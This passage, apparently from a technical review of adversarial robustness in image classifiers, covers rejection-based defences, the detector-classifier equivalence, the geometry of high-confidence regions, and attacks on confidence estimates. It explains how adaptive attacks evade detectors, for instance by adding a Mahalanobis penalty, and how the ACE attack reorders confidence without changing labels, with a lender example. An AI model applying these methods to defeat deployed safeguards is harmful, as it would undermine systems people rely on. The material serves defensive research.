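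Stutz and colleagues see the need for so many attacks as a sign that CCAT is harder to break, but it is also a reason to doubt the final error rate of 39.1%. That figure combines 84 runs across seven attacks, and the best single run reached only 23.6%. Different runs found different errors, so more runs would probably have found more. For ordinary adversarial training, the best single run reached 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%.

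### Results for seen and unseen perturbations

Both kinds of network in the next table could reject images, and their thresholds were set in the same way. The error rate is calculated over test images that have at least one accepted version within the budget, and is the share of them for which an attack found an accepted version with a wrong label. "Ordinary" means adversarial training on batches of half clean and half attacked images.

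| Allowed change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| l-infinity, as in training | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| l-infinity, larger | 100.0% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| l2 | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
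| l1 | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| l0 | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

The training budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two collections, and the larger budgets were 0.4 and 0.06. The l2 budgets were 3 for MNIST and 2 for the others. Elsewhere the paper gives different CIFAR-10 figures for CCAT, with 8.7% instead of 6.7% on clean images and 67.9% instead of 68.4% under the training budget.

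Against the perturbations used in training, CCAT did better than ordinary adversarial training only on SVHN. A much larger adversarially trained network, TRADES, had an error rate of 43.5% on CIFAR-10 under the same budget. CCAT's main advantage was against perturbations that were not used to train either network, although it had almost no advantage under the larger l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10. CCAT also rejected every image that an attack generated from random noise, while the ordinary networks accepted between 75% and 100% of them.

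However, the l2 results for CCAT on SVHN and CIFAR-10 cannot be right. If no intensity changes by more than 0.03, the l2 length of the perturbation is at most $0.03 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.66, so every perturbation within the training budget is also within the l2 budget of 2. The true l2 error rate should therefore be at least as high as the l-infinity rate, apart from a small effect from the number of images that have an accepted version. Yet the measured l2 rates are 10 points lower on SVHN and 16 points lower on CIFAR-10, so the l2 attacks must have missed many errors. CCAT may still be much better than ordinary adversarial training here, but by less than the table shows.

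CCAT protects a classifier by keeping most of the errors that attacks cause below the confidence threshold, not by pushing the decision boundary away from the photographs. With no threshold, attacks caused errors on 91.0% of SVHN images and 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 56.9% and 61.3% for ordinary adversarial training.

### A robust detector is a slow robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that casts doubt on many detection claims. A detector here is any classifier that can reject an image, including one with a confidence threshold. It is robust for a photograph at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the photograph correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every changed version within $\varepsilon$. Tramèr showed how to turn a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ into a classifier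 that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

The new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts, and returns the label the detector gives that image.

Suppose a detector labels a cat photograph "cat" if it has been changed by at most 2 units, rejects it for changes from 2 to 8 units, and answers "dog" beyond 8. The detector is therefore robust at distance 8. An attacker moves the image 4 units, and the detector rejects it. The new classifier searches within 4 units of the attacked image, which covers changes from 0 to 8, and every accepted version there is a "cat". If the attacker had moved the image 5 units, the search would have covered changes from 1 to 9 and could have returned "dog".

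The general proof uses the same distances. The attacked image is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the photograph, and the search goes at most another $\varepsilon/2$, so every version it considers is within $\varepsilon$ of the photograph. A robust detector gives none of these a wrong label. The search always finds a version the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the photograph itself, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked image. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

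Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every image that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. If this detector accepted a wrong label at distance $\varepsilon$, the point halfway back to the original photograph would have the same wrong label, which would contradict the classifier's robustness at $\varepsilon/2$. The drawback is that the detector also rejects ordinary photographs that lie close to a boundary.

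Both constructions are slow because they search a space with thousands of dimensions for each image, but they are useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr compared the accuracy claimed for each of 14 published detectors with the best known robust accuracy of a classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows five of the claims for CIFAR-10.

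| Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| l2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| l2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| l-infinity, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |

Only the fourth claim is below what classifiers had already achieved. The claim in the last row is for a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual a network's internal features are. Stutz and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and found an error rate of 94.1% at a perturbation budget of only 0.03, or about 8/255, even though their attacks did not take the detector into account.

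The argument does not prove that a detection claim is false, because unlimited computing time during classification might produce a much more robust classifier. Tramèr considers this unlikely, since the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. For instance, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The most common explanation for the inflated claims is that the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which did not try to evade them.

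In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifier with certified (mathematically proven) robustness had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Rejection therefore roughly doubled the perturbation size at which similar robust accuracy could be certified, about as much as the theorem allows.

The comparison needs updating as classifiers improve. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers now reach about 75% at 8/255, so a claim that a detector achieves much more than that at 16/255 deserves the same suspicion. A claim can also pass this check and be wrong. CCAT's l2 result on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with about 48% robust accuracy at a distance of 1. That is in line with the best classifiers in the comparison, which had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, but the l-infinity results show that it is too high.

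### Does the answer survive small changes?

A different way to decide what to reject is to change the image slightly and see whether the answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared this approach with using the confidence alone. They applied six mild changes to each image: a 2° rotation, more brightness, more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is

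$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D),$$

where $S$ is the share of changes that leave the label the same and $D$ is the average change in confidence. An image that keeps its label five times out of six, with an average confidence change of 0.1, scores 0.87.

On clean images, the consistency score was worse than the ordinary softmax confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, its AUROC averaged 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

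Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest logits of the clean image, and let $\Delta$ be the change in all the logits. A change of label requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

In the logits (4, 2, 0), the gap between the top two is 2, so the label can change only if the logits move by at least $\sqrt{2}$, for example to (3, 3, 0). Whether an image keeps its label therefore depends on this gap, which can be computed from the clean output, and on how far the logits move. Among images with similar gaps, the distance moved barely predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.515.

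With little computation, the same inequality gives a guarantee against the six mild changes. Kalita and Singh measured how far the logits moved on a separate set of unlabelled images, and certified a new image only if its gap was large compared with nearly all of these movements. With the limit set at 5%, at most 5% of images should be both certified and changed by one of the six operations. In the worst of 84 runs, the figure was 0.3%. The guarantee does not cover computed attacks, and it depends on new images resembling the ones used to set the limit.

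Consistency was more useful where confidence was misleading. On images with added noise, it detected errors better than the logit gap did, partly because blurring removes some of the noise. But combining consistency with confidence gave almost no benefit on noisy images unless the combination had been fitted to labelled examples of similar noise.

It also helped against PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The next table gives the AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones, averaged over 14 CIFAR-10 networks.

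| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Softmax confidence does worse than guessing, as it did for the ordinary network that Hein and colleagues tested. The method in the last row uses the same six changes but measures how far they move the features in the network's second-to-last layer. This works better than measuring changes in the label and the confidence.

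Kalita and Singh then tried an adaptive attack on four of the networks. It maximises the usual cross-entropy loss minus $\lambda$ times a penalty for instability under the six changes (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to CCAT's).

| Budget | $\lambda$ | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
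| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that, with this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep the answer stable, but can rarely do both. The rows with $\lambda = 5$ are weak evidence for this. The penalty favours stability of whatever label the image currently has, including the correct one, so a large weight discourages changing the label. More than 90% of the attacked images in those rows kept their original label, and the very low AUROC mostly reflects how stable the labels were in these failed attacks.

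An attacker could avoid this by first finding a misclassified image and then adjusting it until the detector accepts it, as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat one of the ten detectors they tested. Kalita and Singh tested only one objective, with 20 steps, and acknowledge that stronger attacks may break the trade-off.

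## How far high-confidence regions extend

The high-confidence region of a class is the set of inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above a stated level. A system that uses this level as its confidence threshold accepts every image in these regions, so the threshold works well only if each region contains little besides ordinary pictures of its class. The noise images of 2014 showed that the regions also contain images that depict nothing, but they did not show how large the regions are or how the regions connect such images to photographs.

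### From a goose to a terrier

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues looked for large, visible changes to an image that leave the network's confidence unchanged. Confidence changes fastest along the gradient, so a short step at a right angle to the gradient hardly affects it. An image with 150,528 intensities has 150,527 such independent directions.

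Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts at a source photograph, such as a goose, and moves towards a target photograph, such as a Scottish terrier. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the difference between the target and the current image.
2. Subtract the part of this difference that lies along the gradient of the loss for "goose".
3. Move part of the way along what remains.
4. Add a small change that raises the confidence in "goose", in case the step lowered it.

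The algorithm stops if the confidence falls more than a set amount below its value on the source photograph.

Suppose the difference is (2, 1) and the gradient is (3, 4). The part of the difference along the gradient is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/25 = 0.4 times the gradient, or (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to (3, 4). With two intensities, this shortens the move by more than half. With 150,528 intensities, removing one direction usually shortens the move very little, so the image can still move almost straight toward the target.

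An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 labelled every image on the path "goose" with very high confidence, although the last one looks like the terrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues got similar results for every pairing of five photographs, which showed the goose, the terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver.

They then measured about 1,000 source photographs with five targets each, on ResNet-50 and on DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The adversarially trained versions were trained on perturbations of up to 4/255. The table compares the final images with their targets. It also gives the average confidence in the source class at the source, along straight lines from the source to the final images, and across triangles formed by the source and two final images.

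| Network | Typical difference from target | Largest difference | Source | Lines | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the typical difference is about two of the 255 intensity steps and the largest is about 12, so the final image resembles an adversarial example made from the terrier. The new finding is that confidence stays high along a straight path from this image to the goose. Standard attacks don't produce such paths. Balasubramanian and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs to give each one another photograph's label, then measured confidence along the straight line between the attacked image and that other photograph.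 The median confidence was high at both ends and near zero in between.

A set is star-like if it contains a point from which straight lines to all its other points stay inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a star-like structure within each high-confidence region, with arms reaching towards perhaps every image of every other class. They extrapolate the number of arms from five targets per photograph, and the whole region need not be star-like. Confidence drops quickly if the image moves even slightly past the end of an arm.

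They offer a partial explanation for the straight paths. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a straight path through $n$ pieces has to be perpendicular to at most $n$ gradients, which typically leaves $150{,}528 - n$ directions.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the triangles that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large changes. Average confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50, which supports this conclusion. For DeiT-S it fell, roughly in line with the lower confidence on the source photographs. The final images for the adversarially trained networks do not contradict those networks' measured robustness, because some intensities differ from those in the target images by far more than 4/255.

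### Measuring the size of a region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure a whole region. They define the perceptual manifold of class $c$ as

$$\text{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample a class's high-confidence region, the researchers start from an image of uniform random noise and raise the log-probability of the class by gradient ascent. They clip the image to the valid range after each step and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

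The participation ratio measures how evenly the images spread over different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Four equal variances give $4^2/4 = 4$. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the sample is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

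The table gives both estimates for networks and for real photographs of one class. The threshold for ResNet-50 was a probability of 0.8. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it was a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the picture and a prompt such as "a photo of a cat".

| Network | Intensities | Participation ratio, network | Photographs | Two-neighbour, network | Photographs |
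|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| CLIP, small images ("cat") | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | – | – |
| CLIP, full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap in dimension between networks' high-confidence regions and photographs "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that this misalignment causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog or a truck must be close to it.

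In one control using CLIP, a string of random letters gave about the same dimension as a prompt describing a bedroom. The estimate may therefore depend more on the space or the search method than on the concept.

### An ellipsoid in image space

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre, and calculated its expected squared distance from a random image:

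$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\, \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2.$$

Here $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The squared difference between two random points in the cube averages 1/6 per coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ directions, and each of these adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is the remaining distance if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the $d$ directions the ellipsoid spans.

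With $D = 3{,}072$ and radii drawn evenly from between 6 and 30, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid has an expected squared distance of 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. A full-dimensional one comes much closer, with a squared distance of about 50 in their simulation. (The formula gives only 11, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.)

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation allowed by a budget of 8/255. In the model, distance therefore falls with dimension, but not far enough to produce adversarial examples. Size also matters, since a full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would still have a squared distance of about 468. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone cannot determine the distance.

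### Does the starting noise inflate the dimension?

Strictly speaking, every nonempty high-confidence region has the full 3,072 dimensions mathematically. The network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, so do all images close enough to it. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has full dimension, because a person who recognises a cat will still recognise it after any very faint change. The estimate of 10 for photographs covers only the pictures that cameras take, so the comparison is between photographs and images found by a search from noise.

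The search stops at the threshold, so its results may keep most of the spread of the noise. A sample of $N$ pure noise images would have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}.$$

Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples, for which this gives 3,063, almost exactly their result for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. For images with 150,528 intensities, a million noise samples would give about 131,000, and more samples would give a higher figure. The ImageNet and CLIP results are also in this range. The two-neighbour estimate has the same problem. Uniform noise images in 3,072 dimensions are more than 20 apart even when they are nearest neighbours in a sample of a million, so short moves hardly change the ratios.

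The participation ratio can equal the full number of dimensions even when a region fills little of the space. If very thin stripes cross a square 0.01 apart, and random points in the square each move to the nearest stripe, the points are still spread evenly in both directions and the participation ratio is 2. Yet the stripes could cover almost none of the square. Likewise, 3,060 dimensions is good evidence that an image the classifier confidently labels "cat" lies close to nearly every noise image, but it does not show that such images fill most of the space.

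The closeness does not depend on starting from noise. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the "truck" class from photographs of other things, the distances were slightly shorter. They did not report the dimension of the images found this way, which would have been a more direct test.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found further support with a different method in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*. They restricted the search to a random flat slice of the 3,072-dimensional image space through a training photograph from another class. In three dimensions, a random line usually meets a plane but not another line. In general, two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. So if slices of $d$ dimensions are just large enough to contain images that the network assigns to the target class, the class region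 behaves like a set of $3{,}072 - d$ dimensions.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension of every class's high-confidence region exceeded 3,000 at a probability threshold of 0.5. The spread of the starting points alone cannot explain this result, because the estimate depends on how few degrees of freedom the search needs to succeed. However, the method as defined does not restrict the search to the cube of valid images, and the ReLU theorem already predicts confident labels far outside that cube.

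### Does a smaller dimension make a network robust?

Salvatore and colleagues tested their explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, using published robust accuracies from AutoAttack. They predicted that more robust networks would have regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random images. Their plots show both trends clearly, although the paper gives no correlation coefficients. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. The squared distance from noise to the region rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

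Most of the sampled images looked like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The participation ratios for these classes were 140, 133 and 80.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the causal claim than they seem. A network is robust when the regions of wrong classes are far from its images, so robust accuracy is closely related to the distance to a region. The measured dimension also depends on this distance. Uniform noise images have a mean squared distance of 256 from their average. If the search moves the images by much less than this, they keep the spread of the noise, but if it moves them by a squared distance of 600, the results depend much more on the network. Adversarial training could therefore lower the measured dimension by pushing the regions away.

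The fixed 90% threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks usually give correctly classified photographs a confidence of only 60–70%, so the region leaves out most real pictures of the class. Multiplying such a network's logits by three would enlarge the region without moving the decision boundaries. The search from noise would then stop earlier, and the measured dimension would probably rise. Setting each network's threshold by its confidence on real photographs would make the comparison fairer.

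A classifier can be robust even when its high-confidence regions have a high measured dimension. The linear classifier described earlier, which tells white from black by adding up the right half of a 100 × 100 image, is robust at 8/255 on its own images. If its score is the logit gap, brightening the right half by about 0.01 would turn almost any noise image into a confident "white". The search would barely change the noise, so the measured dimension would be close to the maximum of 10,000. Among the real networks, one with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, close to the 3,060 of a network with no robust accuracy.

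The 2022 study by Stanislav Fort, Surya Ganguli and colleagues found the opposite trend. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to common image corruptions such as those in CIFAR-10-C. Dimension was also higher with larger training sets and wider networks, and lower in networks trained on random labels. These tests did not involve adversarial attacks, and the two studies estimated dimension differently, so both can be right. Together, though, they make it hard to claim that lowering the dimension always helps.

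A more direct experiment would be to lower the dimension during training, without adversarial examples, and then measure robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was explicitly trained to lower the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that training can lower it, but they have not shown that this would make a network robust.

### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the training data instead of the size of the regions. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

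$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. For example, a texture might appear in most photographs of cats and few of dogs, yet be so faint that an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so the network learns to use the texture as well as ears and tails.

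Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the experiment described earlier, in which they trained networks on adversarial examples labeled with the wrong class. Only the non-robust features in these images matched the labels. In the random version, they picked the wrong class at random. In the fixed version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every altered dog image might be labeled a cat. The table shows these networks' accuracy on unaltered test images with their true labels.

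| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy in the last row is the most surprising result. A network that had learned to label anything with a dog's visible features as a cat would do worse than guessing on the test set, so this network must have learned many real cat features from images that look like dogs.

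They also did the reverse, using an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training images so that the images contained mainly the features this network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy under attack, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

Non-robust features explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another, since both learn from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that these features need not explain every adversarial example. They cite examples constructed by Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of network weights.

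Non-robust features could explain why the whole high-confidence region shrinks in robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues object that they cannot, but the objection is not strong. If adversarial training stops a network from relying on thousands of faint patterns, images optimized to be confidently classified as "cat" have to be made from the fewer patterns that still affect the classification. These images would have more in common, which would lower their measured dimension. The size of the region describes how far the network's responses extend in directions that people ignore, and non-robust features can explain why it responds to those directions.

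The feature account explains less about images that resemble no photograph. The training data can make a faint cat texture predictive, but it does little to determine how a classifier labels static, because it contains none. CLIP's confident matches for prompts of random letters are especially hard to attribute to features that predict a class, since no class of photographs corresponds to such a prompt.

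### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

Researchers can also explore a region by degrading a photograph while keeping its label. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reversed the usual attack by lowering the loss for the correct label while requiring a large change to the image. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the Inception v3 network, nearly every image kept its label with changes of up to 16 intensity steps. At 80 steps, their best method kept about 91% of the labels, although the images were already badly degraded at 40 steps. Other networks correctly classified fewer than 5% of the most heavily altered images.

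Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested whether people can recognise images that his attack moves at least a set l2 distance from the original while keeping the network confident in the correct label. At distances up to 16, a ResNet-18 labelled every attacked CIFAR-10 image correctly with a confidence of about 1.0. A distance of 16 corresponds to a typical change of 0.29 per intensity value, about as large as the spread of uniform noise.

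The table shows how often five volunteers and a separately trained VGG-11 network recognised the images. The last column gives VGG-11's accuracy when random noise of the same length replaced the attack.

| l2 distance | ResNet-18 | People | VGG-11 | VGG-11, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 96.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 64% | 15% |
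| 16 | 100% | 8% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The human figures come from a small pilot, with only 12 answers at the largest distance, but the decline is too large to be due to chance. People chose "cannot tell" in 83% of those answers. VGG-11 did better on the attacked images than on images with random noise, so the attack left some class information that another network could use. CLIP showed the opposite pattern on ImageNet photographs, recognising 33% of the most heavily attacked images and 61% of those with equally strong random noise.

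Borji then set several detectors to flag 5% of ordinary images. Detectors based on the maximum softmax probability and on an energy score computed from the logits flagged none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. This is almost inevitable, because the attack drives confidence towards 1 and these detectors flag weak outputs. The calibration error was also about zero, but only because Borji counted the original label as correct. If a picture no longer shows a recognisable frog, one could just as well count "frog" as wrong, which would make the calibration error close to 1.

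A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of the network's internal features flagged 100% of the same images. Borji then added a small penalty for this distance to the attack. Detection fell to 0%, while every image kept its label and the changes stayed just as large. A second detector fitted to different data failed in the same way, so the attacker did not need access to the exact detector. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43–50% of the images even before the attack was adapted to it.

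Adversarial training did not help either. A network with 45% robust accuracy against PGD still did not change its label for any heavily altered image. This agrees with the long confident paths Balasubramanian and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks. It is also compatible with the lower dimensions Salvatore and colleagues measured, because a region can be narrow in most directions and extend far in others.

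Comparing two networks' predictions might catch more of these images. On the ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 agreed with the attacked ResNet-152 on only about 10% of images at an l2 distance of 61, and on almost none at larger distances. This check would be less useful on MNIST, where the networks agreed about 97% of the time. Borji did not test an attack designed to keep both networks confident.

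## Attacks that change the confidence and keep the label

An attacker can make a confidence threshold useless without causing any new misclassifications. A threshold works only because wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If small changes to the images reverse this order, the system rejects its right answers and accepts its wrong ones.

### Swapping the order of right and wrong answers

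Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack of this kind called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). ACE computes the gradient of the network's confidence $p_{\hat{y}}$ in its own predicted label $\hat{y}$, then moves every intensity by $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x \mp \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, p_{\hat{y}}(x)\big).$$

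The sign is minus if the predicted label is right, which lowers the confidence, and plus if the label is wrong, which raises the confidence. If the step changes the label, ACE halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, ACE leaves the image unchanged.

ACE works with unusually small perturbations because it can reverse the order of two confidence scores with a smaller logit shift than a label change would require. Suppose a two-class network labels one image correctly with a logit gap of 3 (95% confidence) and another wrongly with a gap of 0.4 (60%). If ACE shifts each gap by 2, confidence in the correct label falls to 73% and confidence in the wrong one rises to 92%. A shift of just over 1.3 would be enough to make the network more confident in the wrong label than in the correct one, whereas an ordinary attack would need a shift of 3 to change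 the first image's label.

In one ImageNet example, the network EfficientNet labelled two pictures "tank". Its confidence was high for the picture of a real tank and low for the other, which showed binoculars. After the attack, its confidence was higher for the binoculars than for the tank.

The attacker needs the true labels to know which answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply them. Some attackers would not need the true labels. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

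### Ten images and a 90% threshold

In this invented example, a system gives an answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

| Image | Label correct? | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.45 |
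| 9 | No | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 10 | No | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Before the attack, the system answers for images 1 to 6. Its coverage, the share of images it answers for, is 60%, and its error rate on those answers is 0%. After the attack, it answers for images 1, 9 and 10, so its coverage is 30% and its error rate is 67%. The classifier's accuracy over all ten images is 80% both times.

Changing the threshold does not repair the system, because the lowest error rate it can now reach is 20%, and only if it answers for every image. Comparing average confidence with accuracy would not reveal the attack either, because the average falls from 0.87 to 0.74, which is slightly closer to the accuracy of 0.80.

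### The effect on ImageNet networks

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage across all thresholds using the area under the risk-coverage curve. This is the average of the error rates the system would have if it answered only for its most confident image, then for its two most confident, and so on up to all of them. In the ten-image example, the average rises from 4% to 44%.

They tested five architectures on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the white-box version, the attacker computes gradients on the network itself. In the black-box version, the attacker can see only the network's labels and computes gradients on ten separately trained ResNet-50 networks. The table gives the average error rate for two of the architectures. The last two rows are calculated from each network's overall error rate $e$. A random order gives an average of $e$, and an order that puts every wrong answer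 first gives $e + e\ln(1/e)$.

| Attack | Budget | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Black-box | 0.0005 | 14.2% | 7.9% |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 43.7% | 18.5% |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 45.7% | 30.1% |
| White-box | 0.00005 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| White-box | 0.005 | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| Random order | – | 24.0% | 22.3% |
| Worst possible order | – | 58.2% | 55.8% |

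Accuracy stayed at 76.01% for ResNet-50 and 77.67% for EfficientNet-B0 in every test. At a budget of 0.005, the white-box attack came close to the worst possible ordering, in which every wrong answer has higher confidence than every correct one. Almost all of the most confident fifth of EfficientNet-B0's answers were wrong. The black-box attack hurt ResNet-50 the most, probably because the attack computed its gradients on ten networks with that architecture.

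A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 of the 255 intensity steps, and a budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a step. An ordinary image file can't store a change as small as an eighth of a step, so the white-box result at 0.0005 matters only if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network. Many of the changes made at 0.005 would round to one full step.

Other ways of estimating confidence were also vulnerable. Averaging the predictions of ten ResNet-50 networks helped against small changes, reducing the average error rate from 26.9% to 13.4% at the white-box budget of 0.0005. At 0.005, the ensemble's average error rate still reached 51.1%. SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output trained to decide which images to reject, had an error rate of 0.67% on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted. The attack raised this to 8.3% with a budget of 0.005. Targeting the softmax confidence did slightly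 more damage than targeting the extra output.

### Four calibration attacks

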